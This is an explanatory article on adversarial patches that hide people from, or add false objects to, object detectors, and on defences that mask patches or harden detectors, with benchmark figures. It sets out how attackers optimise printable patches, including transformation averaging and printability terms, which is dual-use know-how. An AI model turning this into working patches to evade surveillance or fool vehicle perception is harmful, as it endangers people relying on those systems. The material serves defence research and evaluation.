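# Defences against adversarial patches on object detectors, and how to test them realistically

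## Object detectors, adversarial patches and what a defence must do

Object detection means finding objects of chosen kinds, such as people, cars or traffic signs, in an image and marking where each one is. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras rely on it. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of the image, that is optimised to make a vision model fail. A person carrying a patch printed on cardboard can walk past a camera without being detected. A defence is any change to the detector, or any processing added before or after it, intended to prevent such failures.

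Research on printed patches began with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana, which changed the classifier's answer from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch about 40 cm square that hid the person holding it from a person detector. Several later attacks on person detectors follow the same procedure.

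### From image to boxes

A detector outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One example is YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked. It belongs to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors widely used in industry. YOLOv2 reduces the whole image to a grid 32 times coarser, so a picture of 416 by 416 pixels becomes 13 by 13 cells. Each cell has five candidate boxes, and for each box the network computes a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box holds any object) and one score per class. A picture of this size therefore has 845 candidates, nearly all of them empty.

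Two clean-up steps follow, which *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) sets out as an algorithm. The software first drops every box whose score is below a confidence threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next highest until none are left. This second step, non-maximum suppression, stops one pedestrian from being reported as several near-identical boxes. To hide that pedestrian, an attacker has to push the score of every candidate box on them below the threshold, because one remaining box is enough for a detection.

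One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. Some newer networks learn to give one box per object, so they need no suppression step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. Published tests of defences lag behind these newer designs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a large benchmark of eleven detectors, in which the newest YOLO version is YOLOv7.

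### IoU and average precision

A detector's box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, counting the overlap once. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, the overlap is 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels, the total area is 24,000 and the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33, although half of each box still lies inside the other. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives 0.75 as a stricter threshold for uses such as autonomous driving.

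Average precision (AP) turns many such judgements into one number. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Take a small test set with four people in it, for which a detector outputs five "person" boxes. The evaluator ranks them by score and recomputes both quantities after each box:

| Score | IoU at least 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
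|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.82 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. To remove dips in the curve, the evaluator first replaces each precision value with the highest one found at the same or any greater recall, as *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) explains. Here precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall range, 0.75 over the next quarter, and zero over the last quarter, because the detector never found the fourth person. The area is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. This is AP@0.5, where 0.5 is the IoU threshold. Papers usually report it as a percentage.

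The older Pascal VOC rule for computing AP samples the curve at 11 recall levels and would give 0.68 here, while the COCO dataset's rule uses 101 levels and gives 0.69. A much larger difference comes from COCO's headline score, which averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and so is lower than AP@0.5 for the same detector. The scores of 40.9 to 57.5 that Jocher and colleagues report for YOLO26 are of this kind, so they aren't comparable with the AP@0.5 figures in papers on patches.

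### Hiding and appearing attacks

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. Suppose the person in the table's second row, with a score of 0.82, picks up a patch and the score falls to 0.31. The network still computes a box in the right place, but if the system reports only boxes that score 0.5 or more, the software discards it.

An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. A pattern on a wall might raise a "stop sign" score from 0.05 to 0.70, and a car might brake for it. One pattern can both hide a real object and make a false one appear. When Thys and colleagues optimised a patch to lower the product of the objectness score and the "person" score, the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to outscore "person".

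The fall from 0.82 to 0.31 also shows that a fixed reporting threshold can change the measured effect of an attack. If the evaluator leaves the 0.31 box in the ranking, AP drops only from 0.69 to 0.63, because the only change is that a correct box now ranks below a wrong one. If the evaluator first discards every box scoring under 0.5, AP drops to 0.42. Attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the attack achieves its goal, depends on a threshold by definition. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted a hiding attack as successful when no "person" box with a score above 0.5 had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. By that rule, the attack on this person counts as a complete success.

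### How a patch differs from faint noise

Much of the earlier research on adversarial attacks studied faint noise, where the attacker may alter every pixel, but each one only slightly. A typical limit is 4 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, which is too small for the eye to notice. The attacker normally has to add this noise after the camera has recorded the image, because nobody can add a chosen faint pattern to every pixel of a live scene. *DPatch* (2018) raises this objection to noise attacks on web cameras and autonomous vehicles.

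A patch changes few pixels, but it can change them by any amount. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) describes patches as clearly visible and easy to print. In Zhang and colleagues' baseline setting, the side of the patch is one fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. For a box of 100 by 200 pixels, that is about 45 pixels, and the patch covers a tenth of the box. The patch is part of the scene, so the camera records it and the attacker needs no access to the camera's data. Brown and colleagues stressed that the attacker also does not need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. One person can make a patch and publish it for others to print.

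Defences built for faint noise assume that every change is small, so they may give little protection against patches. But a patch is conspicuous and sits in one place, which gives a defender something to look for. Attackers have reduced this advantage with naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, usually because a generative model produced them, and with adversarial textures, which cover a whole surface such as a shirt and trousers.

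### What the attacker optimises

Most patch attacks on detectors solve some version of one problem. Write p for the patch, x for an image and t for a random transformation of the patch, and let A(x, p, t) be the image with the transformed patch in place. The attacker looks for the p that minimises

average over x and t of D(A(x, p, t)) + α · TV(p) + β · NPS(p)

D is the detector loss. In a hiding attack, it is the detector's score for the object, so a low value means the detector is close to missing the object. In an appearing attack, the sign is reversed because the attacker wants to raise the false object's score. The attacker changes only the patch, and the detector's parameters stay fixed.

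This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker optimises the patch over many random changes of size, angle and lighting so that it still works when they vary. Without EOT, a patch might work in one photograph but fail as soon as the wearer took a step. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, rescaled it, added noise, and varied brightness and contrast. These changes do not imitate a patch turned side-on to the camera or creased by a moving body. An evaluator should check which changes were used, because a patch tested outside the conditions it was optimised for is a weak attack, and stopping it is little evidence that a defence works. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that a version of EOT that accounts for geometry widened the range of views from which a patch worked.

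TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for speckle and low for smooth areas of colour, and fine speckle tends not to survive printing and camera blur. NPS, the non-printability score, measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. Brown and colleagues left this term out and thought this might explain why their printed patch worked less well on a third-party phone application. The weights α and β set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for smoothness and printability. They can also affect test results, since some defences look for rough texture and will do better against a rough patch than a smooth one.

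Thys and colleagues pasted patches onto photographs of pedestrians and measured recall at a score threshold of 0.4. They used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as ground truth, so recall started at 100%. A square of random noise in the same position reduced it to 87.14%, presumably because it covered part of the body. The best optimised patch reduced it to 26.46%. The optimisation accounts only for the difference between 87.14% and 26.46%, and a test needs a random-patch control to separate that effect from obstruction.

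### What the attacker knows

Four terms describe the attacker's knowledge, and claims about defences often turn on them.

- A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the detector, including its parameters.
- In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker designs the patch against the undefended detector and then tries it on the defended one.
- In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs it against the defended system, with knowledge of the defence as well as the detector.
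- In a transfer attack, the attacker designs it against one model or defence and tries it on another.

These terms overlap, and "white-box" is the most likely to mislead, because an attack can be white-box towards the detector and take no account of the defence. Zheng and colleagues describe their main dataset as a white-box setting that allows worst-case measurement. But the attackers knew the detectors and not the defences, so the dataset represents the worst case only for an undefended detector. The benchmark covers adaptive attacks in a separate experiment.

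A defence can look fairly good against a non-adaptive attack but do far worse against an adaptive one. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Faster R-CNN that had undergone adversarial training (AT), meaning training on attacked inputs so that the model learns to resist them. They dressed a simulated person in clothes with an optimised texture. The defended detector kept an AP of 62.65% when they optimised the texture against the undefended detector, but only 5.97% when they optimised it against the defended detector itself.

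Transfer attacks need less knowledge of the target detector, but they are usually weaker. For example, the patches of Thys and colleagues did not transfer well from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN.

### Three ways to test

In a digital overlay, the tester pastes the patch into an existing image using a simple two-dimensional transformation. In realistic rendering, the tester attaches the patch to a surface in a three-dimensional scene and computes what a camera would record from each viewpoint. In a physical trial, the tester prints the patch, places it in a real scene and films it.

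Digital overlays are quick to make and easy to repeat, so most published results use them, but they can exaggerate the threat. Yuan and Zhang compared overlays with photographs of real printed patches and found that, at close range and a steep angle, overlays could have a high success rate when the printed patch almost never worked. Digital tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the patch is small or the attack isn't adapted to the defence.

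### What a defence must do

A defence has to restore correct detection under attack. The detector must find the person again in a hiding attack, and stop detecting the false object in an appearing attack while still detecting the real ones. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, person AP@0.5 without a defence averaged 30.74% across the eleven detectors and the hiding attacks, which were non-adaptive. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary image content, raised this average to 76.53%, the highest of any defence tested.

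A defence must also preserve clean performance, which is how well the defended detector works when no attack is present. Patches will rarely appear in view of most cameras, so any loss mostly affects ordinary use. Even harmless patterns can trigger a defence. When Zhang and colleagues dressed their simulated person in a random texture with no adversarial content, the undefended Faster R-CNN scored an AP of 88.52%. The score fell to 48.46% with Segment and Complete, a defence that finds suspected patches and removes them from the image.

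A defence must also run fast enough for its use. YOLO26 takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor, depending on model size. With a camera recording 25 frames a second, the detector and defence together have 40 milliseconds per frame. PAD, one of the stronger defences in Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, needed about 30 seconds per image.

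## Defences that find the patch and remove it

Most published defences for object detectors alter the image before the detector runs. They search for pixels that may belong to a patch, mark them in a mask, and black out, blur or repaint the masked area. The detector stays the same, so an operator can add such a defence to a detector that somebody else trained.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a small patch can disturb predictions for objects some distance away, because values inside a deep network depend on large areas of the image. These defences therefore try to remove the whole patch. A mask that misses part of the patch may leave the person hidden from the detector, and a mask that covers part of the person may also hide them. The defences differ mainly in the cue they use to choose which pixels to remove, and each cue relies on an assumption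 about patches that an attacker may be able to violate.

### Sharp pixel changes: Local Gradients Smoothing

Early patches looked like dense coloured noise, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this as their cue. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) first computes the gradient at each pixel, which is the size of the brightness change from that pixel to its neighbours. It rescales these values so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. It then divides the result into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and keeps only the blocks whose average is above 0.1. In those blocks it multiplies each pixel by

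1 − λ · g

where g is the rescaled gradient and λ sets the strength, with λ · g capped at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel whose g is 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. LGS therefore darkens edges and speckle inside suspicious blocks and leaves the flat areas between them almost unchanged.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on an image classifier, not a detector. A noise patch covering about 2% of the image cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and LGS raised it to 70.90%. On images without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy to 71.05%, presumably because it also darkened real detail.

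LGS assumes that a patch is rougher than the rest of the scene. Leaves, brickwork and patterned clothes can be just as rough, and the total variation term in the usual attack objective makes patches smoother. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues judged that LGS's smoothing could not remove most current patches. In their benchmark, they kept its method of finding suspicious regions but filled those regions in completely, so the LGS scores they report are for a modified version.

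### High entropy: Jedi

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a window are. If value i makes up a share pᵢ of the pixels, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If 256 brightness values are equally common in a window, each has a share of 1/256. Since log₂(1/256) is −8, the entropy is 8 bits. If the window has only two values, each in half of the pixels, the entropy is 1 bit. A window with a single value has an entropy of 0.

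This calculation ignores where the pixels are. A fine black-and-white checkerboard has the sharpest possible edges but an entropy of only 1 bit, while a wide, smooth ramp from black to white has no sharp edges but an entropy of about 8 bits. LGS would flag the checkerboard, and Jedi would be more likely to flag the ramp.

Tarchoun and colleagues checked the cue by comparing the entropy of 50 by 50 pixel samples from photographs and from patches. The patches' mean entropy was at least 30% higher, though the two ranges overlapped slightly. They also tracked the entropy of one patch during its optimisation. The patch began as a uniform square, and its entropy soon passed the average for photographs and approached that of random noise. They suggest that a patch needs high entropy because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area, but say this still needs a theoretical proof.

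Jedi computes the entropy of a window as it slides across the image and keeps the windows above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images from the same setting. The operator chooses w₁ to set how cautious the system is, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the current image. The windows that remain often cover only parts of the patch, along with scattered fragments where the scene has natural edges. Jedi deletes the scattered fragments and gives the rest to an autoencoder, a small network trained to turn partial coverage of a patch into a complete patch-shaped mask. Jedi then inpaints the masked area from the border inwards, computing each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby pixels outside the mask.

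Jedi's main weakness is a busy background, which can have as much entropy as a patch. Tarchoun and colleagues tested ordinary, unnatural-looking patches on images of people. On indoor images from the CASIA dataset, the patches cut AP from 91.47% to 39.60%, and Jedi restored it to 88.21%. On outdoor photographs from the INRIA Person dataset, which many patch studies use, AP fell from 53.22% to 12.17%, and Jedi restored it only to 28.03%. With naturalistic patches on INRIA, Jedi located 38.80% of patches and LGS located 73.11%, counting a mask as correct if its IoU with the patch was above 0.5. These figures fit poorly with the paper's claim that Jedi resists naturalistic patches, although Jedi recovered more detections than LGS in the same setting.

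*Saliuitl: Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs* (2025) criticises empirical defences for relying on a fixed threshold on one characteristic, such as entropy. Jedi's threshold does vary from image to image, but someone still has to supply the clean-image statistics and the weights. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Jedi's default settings worked less well in their tests, and retuned it for some patches.

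### Trained locators: SAC, NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO

A defender can also train a network on examples to recognise patches. For Segment and Complete (SAC), Liu and colleagues trained a segmentation network to label every pixel as patch or not patch. They first attacked an ordinary detector to make 55,000 training images, each with a 100×100-pixel patch. They then optimised new patches to make the segmentation network miss them, and trained it on those too, mixed with clean images. This second stage, called self adversarial training, does not involve the object detector, so the same segmentation network can protect different detectors.

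The segmentation network may still mark only part of a patch, so SAC has a second step, shape completion, which assumes that patches are square. Suppose a patch is 100 pixels wide and the algorithm tolerates an error of 30% of its area, or 3,000 pixels. SAC checks every 100-pixel square in the image and masks each one that differs from the segmentation network's output by at most 3,000 pixels, counting both missed and wrongly marked pixels. If the network made no more than 3,000 errors, the true patch is one of these squares, so the final mask covers all of it.

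This guarantee depends on the segmentation network's accuracy, and nothing limits the network's errors on a new kind of patch. If the network marks no pixels, every square 100 pixels wide differs from its output by 10,000 pixels, so SAC adds no mask. The guarantee also requires the patch size to be on a list of candidates, which were 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels for COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For patches that may not be square, SAC combines the completed mask with the network's original output.

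SAC works well on patches like those it was trained on. In Liu and colleagues' tests on COCO, non-adaptive patches 100 pixels wide cut mean AP over all classes (mAP) from 49.0% to 14.4%. SAC raised mAP to 45.0% and left the score on clean images unchanged. But on naturalistic patches, SAC often finds nothing. Jing and colleagues found that its mask covered at least half of the patch 100% of the time for noise patches made with the DPatch attack, but 29.69% of the time for one naturalistic patch and between 0% and 1.33% for five others.

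NAPGuard, named after naturalistic adversarial patches, is an object detector whose only class is the patch. Its training aims to make it focus on features that different patches share, and when it runs, a further step suppresses features typical of ordinary pictures. For their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues trained it on GAP, a dataset with 25 types of patch.

NAPGuard outputs rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches, which Zheng and colleagues blame for its weaker results on irregular shapes. Their figures suggest that shape is a small part of the problem. With NAPGuard in place, person AP@0.5 was 78.54% for a square patch, 75.49% for a round one and 74.09% for a dog-shaped one, but 52.21% for a rectangular patch from AdvCloak, an attack method absent from NAPGuard's training data. The attacks differ in strength, so the comparison is rough. NAPGuard can also do worse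 when the scene changes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard located patches with an AP@0.5 of 99.46% on INRIA but only 42.92% to 58.15% on four other datasets. NAPGuard often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch altogether.

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, built the patch locator into the detector by adding a "patch" class to the last layer of YOLOv2. With 20 ordinary classes, their Ad-YOLO outputs 26 numbers for each candidate box instead of 25. YOLOv2 can detect two overlapping objects, so they trained Ad-YOLO to report both the patch and the person behind it, without erasing anything. To compare it with other defences, Zheng and colleagues turned its "patch" boxes into masks and filled them in.

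Ad-YOLO depends on its training patches being representative of the ones it will meet. Ji and colleagues alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it, producing four successive models. They ran five attacks on each model and saved ten patches from each attack, then used 160 of the 200 patches for training and kept 40 for testing. Person AP was 79.70% on the training patches and images, and 77.82% when both the patches and the images were new. But all 200 patches came from the attack method of Thys and colleagues, so the test covered only new patches from the same kind of attack used in training.

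Adding a patch class does not stop the network from also labelling the patch as a person. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of appearing attacks, false "person" detections had higher accuracy with Ad-YOLO than with no defence on five of six detectors.

### Surroundings and compression: PAD

Jing and colleagues designed PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) to work without example patches. They assumed that a patch's content is unrelated to its surroundings, and that its image quality differs from that of the rest of the image because it came from a different source.

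To test the first assumption, PAD compares each window with its neighbours above, below, left and right, using mutual information:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing window B reduces the uncertainty about window A. If half the pixels in each window are black and half are white, each window has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 bit if every pixel in B matches the pixel in the same position in A, and 0 if the pixels in B give no clue to those in A. Using mutual information is meant to avoid Jedi's difficulty with busy scenes. Two adjacent parts of a hedge both have high entropy but should still be related to each other, whereas a patch should share little with the coat around it. By this reasoning, low mutual information should indicate a patch, but the paper's formulas put mutual information on the map directly and then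 keep the highest values. Anyone reimplementing PAD should check how the released code handles this.

The second cue comes from JPEG compression, which rounds off fine detail. Compressing an image again changes a region least when the new quality setting is close to the one previously used on that region. PAD recompresses the image at different settings and records how much each pixel changes. A pasted patch that was compressed differently from the rest of the image should stand out.

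PAD rescales the two maps, averages them and keeps the highest fifth of the values. It then removes isolated specks and fills small gaps, which leaves a rough outline of the suspected patch. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines every region in a picture, to get cleaner borders. PAD blacks out each region with at least half its area inside the rough outline.

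Because PAD keeps the highest fifth of values in every image, it marks some pixels as suspicious even in a clean image, and the later steps have to discard them. In Jing and colleagues' tests, those steps mostly succeeded, and mAP on clean images fell by only 0.02 points with Faster R-CNN. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* found that PAD sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. SAM can make such a mistake worse, since its regions may be whole walls or people.

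The compression cue may also inflate PAD's scores in digital tests, where the patch is pasted into the image. Jing and colleagues ran PAD with each cue alone against five patches on the detector YOLOv8n. Compression alone did better than mutual information alone on four of the five patches, and came within three points of the full method on all five. But when a camera records a printed patch, the patch and the scene go through the same lens and the same compression. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the compression cue may then weaken and that mutual information matters more.

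### Generative models: NutNet, DIFFender and DisPatch

Generative defences try to reproduce the input using a model of what ordinary images look like, and treat the parts that come out differently as suspect. The defender needs no example patches, but the model has to cover the kinds of scene the camera will record.

NutNet divides the image into blocks, uses an autoencoder to compress and rebuild each one, and covers badly rebuilt blocks with a uniform grey. An autoencoder can sometimes rebuild content it was not trained on, including patches, so NutNet uses "destructive training", which is meant to make the network rebuild only clean image content. The autoencoder may also rebuild an unusual but harmless object badly, in which case NutNet masks it too. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet tended to mistake background for patches, and average person AP@0.5 on their clean images fell from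 92.70% to 89.41%.

DIFFender locates and repaints the patch using a diffusion model, which produces pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. One tuned text prompt is used to locate the patch and another to guide the repainting. DIFFender assumes the model will treat a patch as foreign to the picture, which is doubtful if the patch is itself a realistic picture. The published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild part of DIFFender for their benchmark. Its modest scores there may be partly due to the rebuilding.

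Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, repaint the entire image before deciding which parts to replace. Their defence, DisPatch, is unrelated to the DPatch attack despite its name. It works as follows:

1. It lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares over the image. A diffusion model repaints the white squares using the black ones as context, and a second pass does the reverse. The repainted squares from both passes make up a complete new image.
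2. It measures how far each pixel's colour has moved and smooths the result to reduce random variation.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes.
4. Pixels in the large-change group take their repainted values, and all the others keep their original ones.

The clustering step needs no threshold, but it always produces a large-change group, even when there is no patch, so DisPatch repaints part of every image. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the replacement is plausible content instead of a blacked-out area. On clean INRIA images, mAP@0.5 rose slightly, from 93.9% to 95.1%, while recall averaged over several IoU thresholds fell from 71.8% to 70.5%. They attribute the rise in mAP to the diffusion model and the detectors both having been trained on COCO. The method assumes that the defender has access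 to the detector's training data, which an operator who bought the detector may not have.

Large patches are a particular problem for the checkerboard. DisPatch works on images of 512 by 512 pixels, with squares 16 pixels wide, so a large patch can span many squares. When the model repaints a square in the middle of the patch, the neighbouring squares it uses as context are also part of the patch. Ma and colleagues report that patch-like patterns sometimes remain visible in the output, although they say these no longer fool the detector. Against hiding attacks, they report an average mAP@0.5 of 68.6% with no defence, 87.2% with PAD and 89.3% with DisPatch.

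For hiding attacks, the fill used for the masked area seems to matter less than finding the patch. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted fills. Black did better than grey, and inpainting helped some defences but not others, but the choice made little difference overall. The fill can matter more for appearing attacks. In examples from Ma and colleagues, PAD found the patches and blacked them out, but two detectors then reported the black shapes as objects.

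### Why naturalistic patches escape

Zheng and colleagues tested two methods that produce naturalistic patches. GNAP searches the outputs of a generative adversarial network (a type of image generator) for a realistic picture that also fools the detector. DM-NAP does the same with a diffusion model. The table shows how much six defences improved person AP@0.5 against these patches and against AdvPatch, an unnatural-looking patch by Thys and colleagues.

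| Defence | AdvPatch (undefended AP 33.89%) | GNAP (undefended AP 73.48%) | DM-NAP (undefended AP 71.23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | +18.48 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| Ad-YOLO | +23.45 | +2.00 | +0.93 |
| NAPGuard | +40.47 | +7.78 | +2.78 |
| PAD | +34.47 | +9.67 | +13.36 |
| DIFFender | +17.70 | −5.97 | +0.85 |
| NutNet | +38.43 | +7.02 | +10.09 |

The gains against GNAP and DM-NAP are much smaller, but those patches also do less damage to an undefended detector. If we take the clean-image average of 92.70% as a rough ceiling, AdvPatch leaves about 59 points to recover and GNAP about 19. PAD recovers about 59% of the loss from AdvPatch and 50% of the loss from GNAP, a much smaller gap than in the raw gains. SAC recovers 31% of the loss from AdvPatch and none of the loss from GNAP.

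Jing and colleagues' results show that SAC can fail even when a patch leaves plenty of room for improvement. One of their naturalistic patches cut the mAP of the detector YOLOv5s from 95.72% to 29.67%. SAC raised it only to 29.77%, while PAD raised it to 58.38%.

Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in five types of patch and found little difference between naturalistic and other patches in the high frequencies, which carry an image's fine detail. This finding does not support the common explanation that defences cannot tell naturalistic patches from their surroundings because the fine detail is similar.

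They propose instead that naturalistic patches have an unfamiliar data distribution, meaning that as a group they look different from the patches that defences were built for. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures using features extracted by a pretrained image network. A low FID means that the sets are alike. The unnatural-looking patches were mostly close to one another, and the naturalistic ones were further away. A locator trained on unnatural-looking patches would then have learned little about naturalistic ones.

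Results for TC-EGA, an attack that makes repeating textures, support this account. Its patches do not look natural, but the ones made to attack YOLOv2 were also far from the main group, and they too got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. An unusual patch can apparently escape these defences without looking natural.

The explanation fits trained locators better than generative defences. NutNet models clean images rather than patches, so a naturalistic patch would escape it by looking too much like a clean image. The evidence is also limited to a correlation across five attack methods, and both of the naturalistic methods in the benchmark used pictures of dogs.

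### Retraining on more kinds of patch

If unfamiliarity is the problem, a more varied training set should help. Zheng and colleagues tested this by retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of their dataset, which contains 94 patches from 13 attack methods. All three improved on the naturalistic patches. With SAC, for example, AP@0.5 under DM-NAP rose from 68.50% to 76.48%. But the training data included patches from the same method, so these gains are weak evidence that the defences would handle new attacks.

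A harder test excluded some attack methods from the training data, including AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which bend and stretch the patch during optimisation to imitate cloth. The table gives AP@0.5 with each defence before and after retraining.

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17% | 71.29% | 34.27% | 64.47% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29% | 22.36% | 8.19% | 37.53% |
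| NAPGuard | 52.21% | 73.16% | 50.21% | 70.89% |

SAC's improvement on AdvCloak shows that a trained locator can generalise to an attack method absent from its training data. It also shows how narrow SAC's original training was. Ad-YOLO was trained on the same new data but gained only four points on the same patch, so a varied training set does not guarantee protection.

The choice of training data mattered too. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on the smaller GAP dataset, it scored 63.19% on AdvCloak, close to the result with their own data, but only 45.06% on AdvTshirt. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches designed for appearing attacks, lowered its score from 52.21% to 43.85% on AdvCloak and from 50.21% to 41.27% on AdvTshirt.

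These results are encouraging for new attacks that resemble those used in training. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt were absent from training, but they are also hiding patches, and Zheng and colleagues made them to attack YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, the same detectors they had used to make many of the training patches. An attacker who knows which patches a locator was trained on can look for one that resembles them less. Even so, leaving a whole attack method out of training is a much better test than leaving out individual patches. Ad-YOLO lost less than two points in its developers' test on new patches from the same method, but scored only 18.29% on AdvCloak.

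Testing only on patches seen in training can also lead a defender to choose the wrong method. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains a patch at all. They trained classifiers on clean images and images with one particular patch, then tested them on that patch or on nine others. Image features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, worked best on the training patch, but features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, worked better on the other nine.

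## Defences that make the detector itself more resistant

A masking defence gives no protection when it fails to recognise the patch. Other defences let the patch reach the detector and try to limit its effect. They cap the unusually large internal signals that patches produce, train the detector on attacked images, or add a defensive pattern to the image. One recent method combines such training with masking.

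### Capping large activations

A convolutional network converts an image into a series of feature maps. Each position on a map holds a feature vector, a list of numbers describing one part of the image. The vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that patches in image classifiers usually produce feature vectors with very large norms.

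A classifier such as ResNet-50 averages the final feature vectors over the whole image and picks the label that best fits the average. Yu, Chen and colleagues explain that a small patch mainly changes the vectors near it, so it can shift the average much only by making those few vectors very long. They estimated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average norm in the clean image, and this held for 99.2% of the images they tested.

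Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) limits this effect. At several points in the network, it computes the average norm m across the feature map and replaces each vector v with

v · min(1, α · m / ‖v‖)

where ‖v‖ is the norm of v and α is a setting, typically 1.0 to 1.1. If m is 10 and α is 1.1, FNC shortens a vector of norm 34 to 11 and leaves one of norm 9 alone. The vector's direction stays the same, so the patch still counts, but hardly more than an average part of the image. FNC adds about 5% to the computation in ResNet-50. Without it, patches reduced the network's accuracy to 0.3%. With it, accuracy was 59.6% even against patches optimised for the defended network, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%.

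This explanation does not fully apply to detectors. YOLO scores each grid cell separately instead of averaging over the whole image, and a hiding patch sits on the person whose score it has to lower. The explanation also assumes the patch is small compared with the image. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested FNC on the detector Faster R-CNN. FNC raised person AP from 37.3% to 53.0% against a patch, but only from 0.2% to 6.0% against an adversarial texture called AdvTexture.

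*Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2022) proposed a related defence, APE. It clips the values in the detector's inner feature maps, according to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). In Li and colleagues' tests, APE reached 47.9% against the patch and less than 1% against AdvTexture.

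### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training (AT) changes the detector's parameters instead of adding a filter. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over x of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct boxes and labels, f is the detector and δ is the attacker's change to the image. L is the detector's loss, which is high when its output is wrong. The inner maximum is the attack, which is the allowed change that does the most harm to the current detector. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The defender chooses which changes to allow, such as faint noise on every pixel or strong changes within one small region, and this choice determines what the detector learns to resist.

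Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training software approximates the solution by changing the pixels in small steps that raise the loss. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

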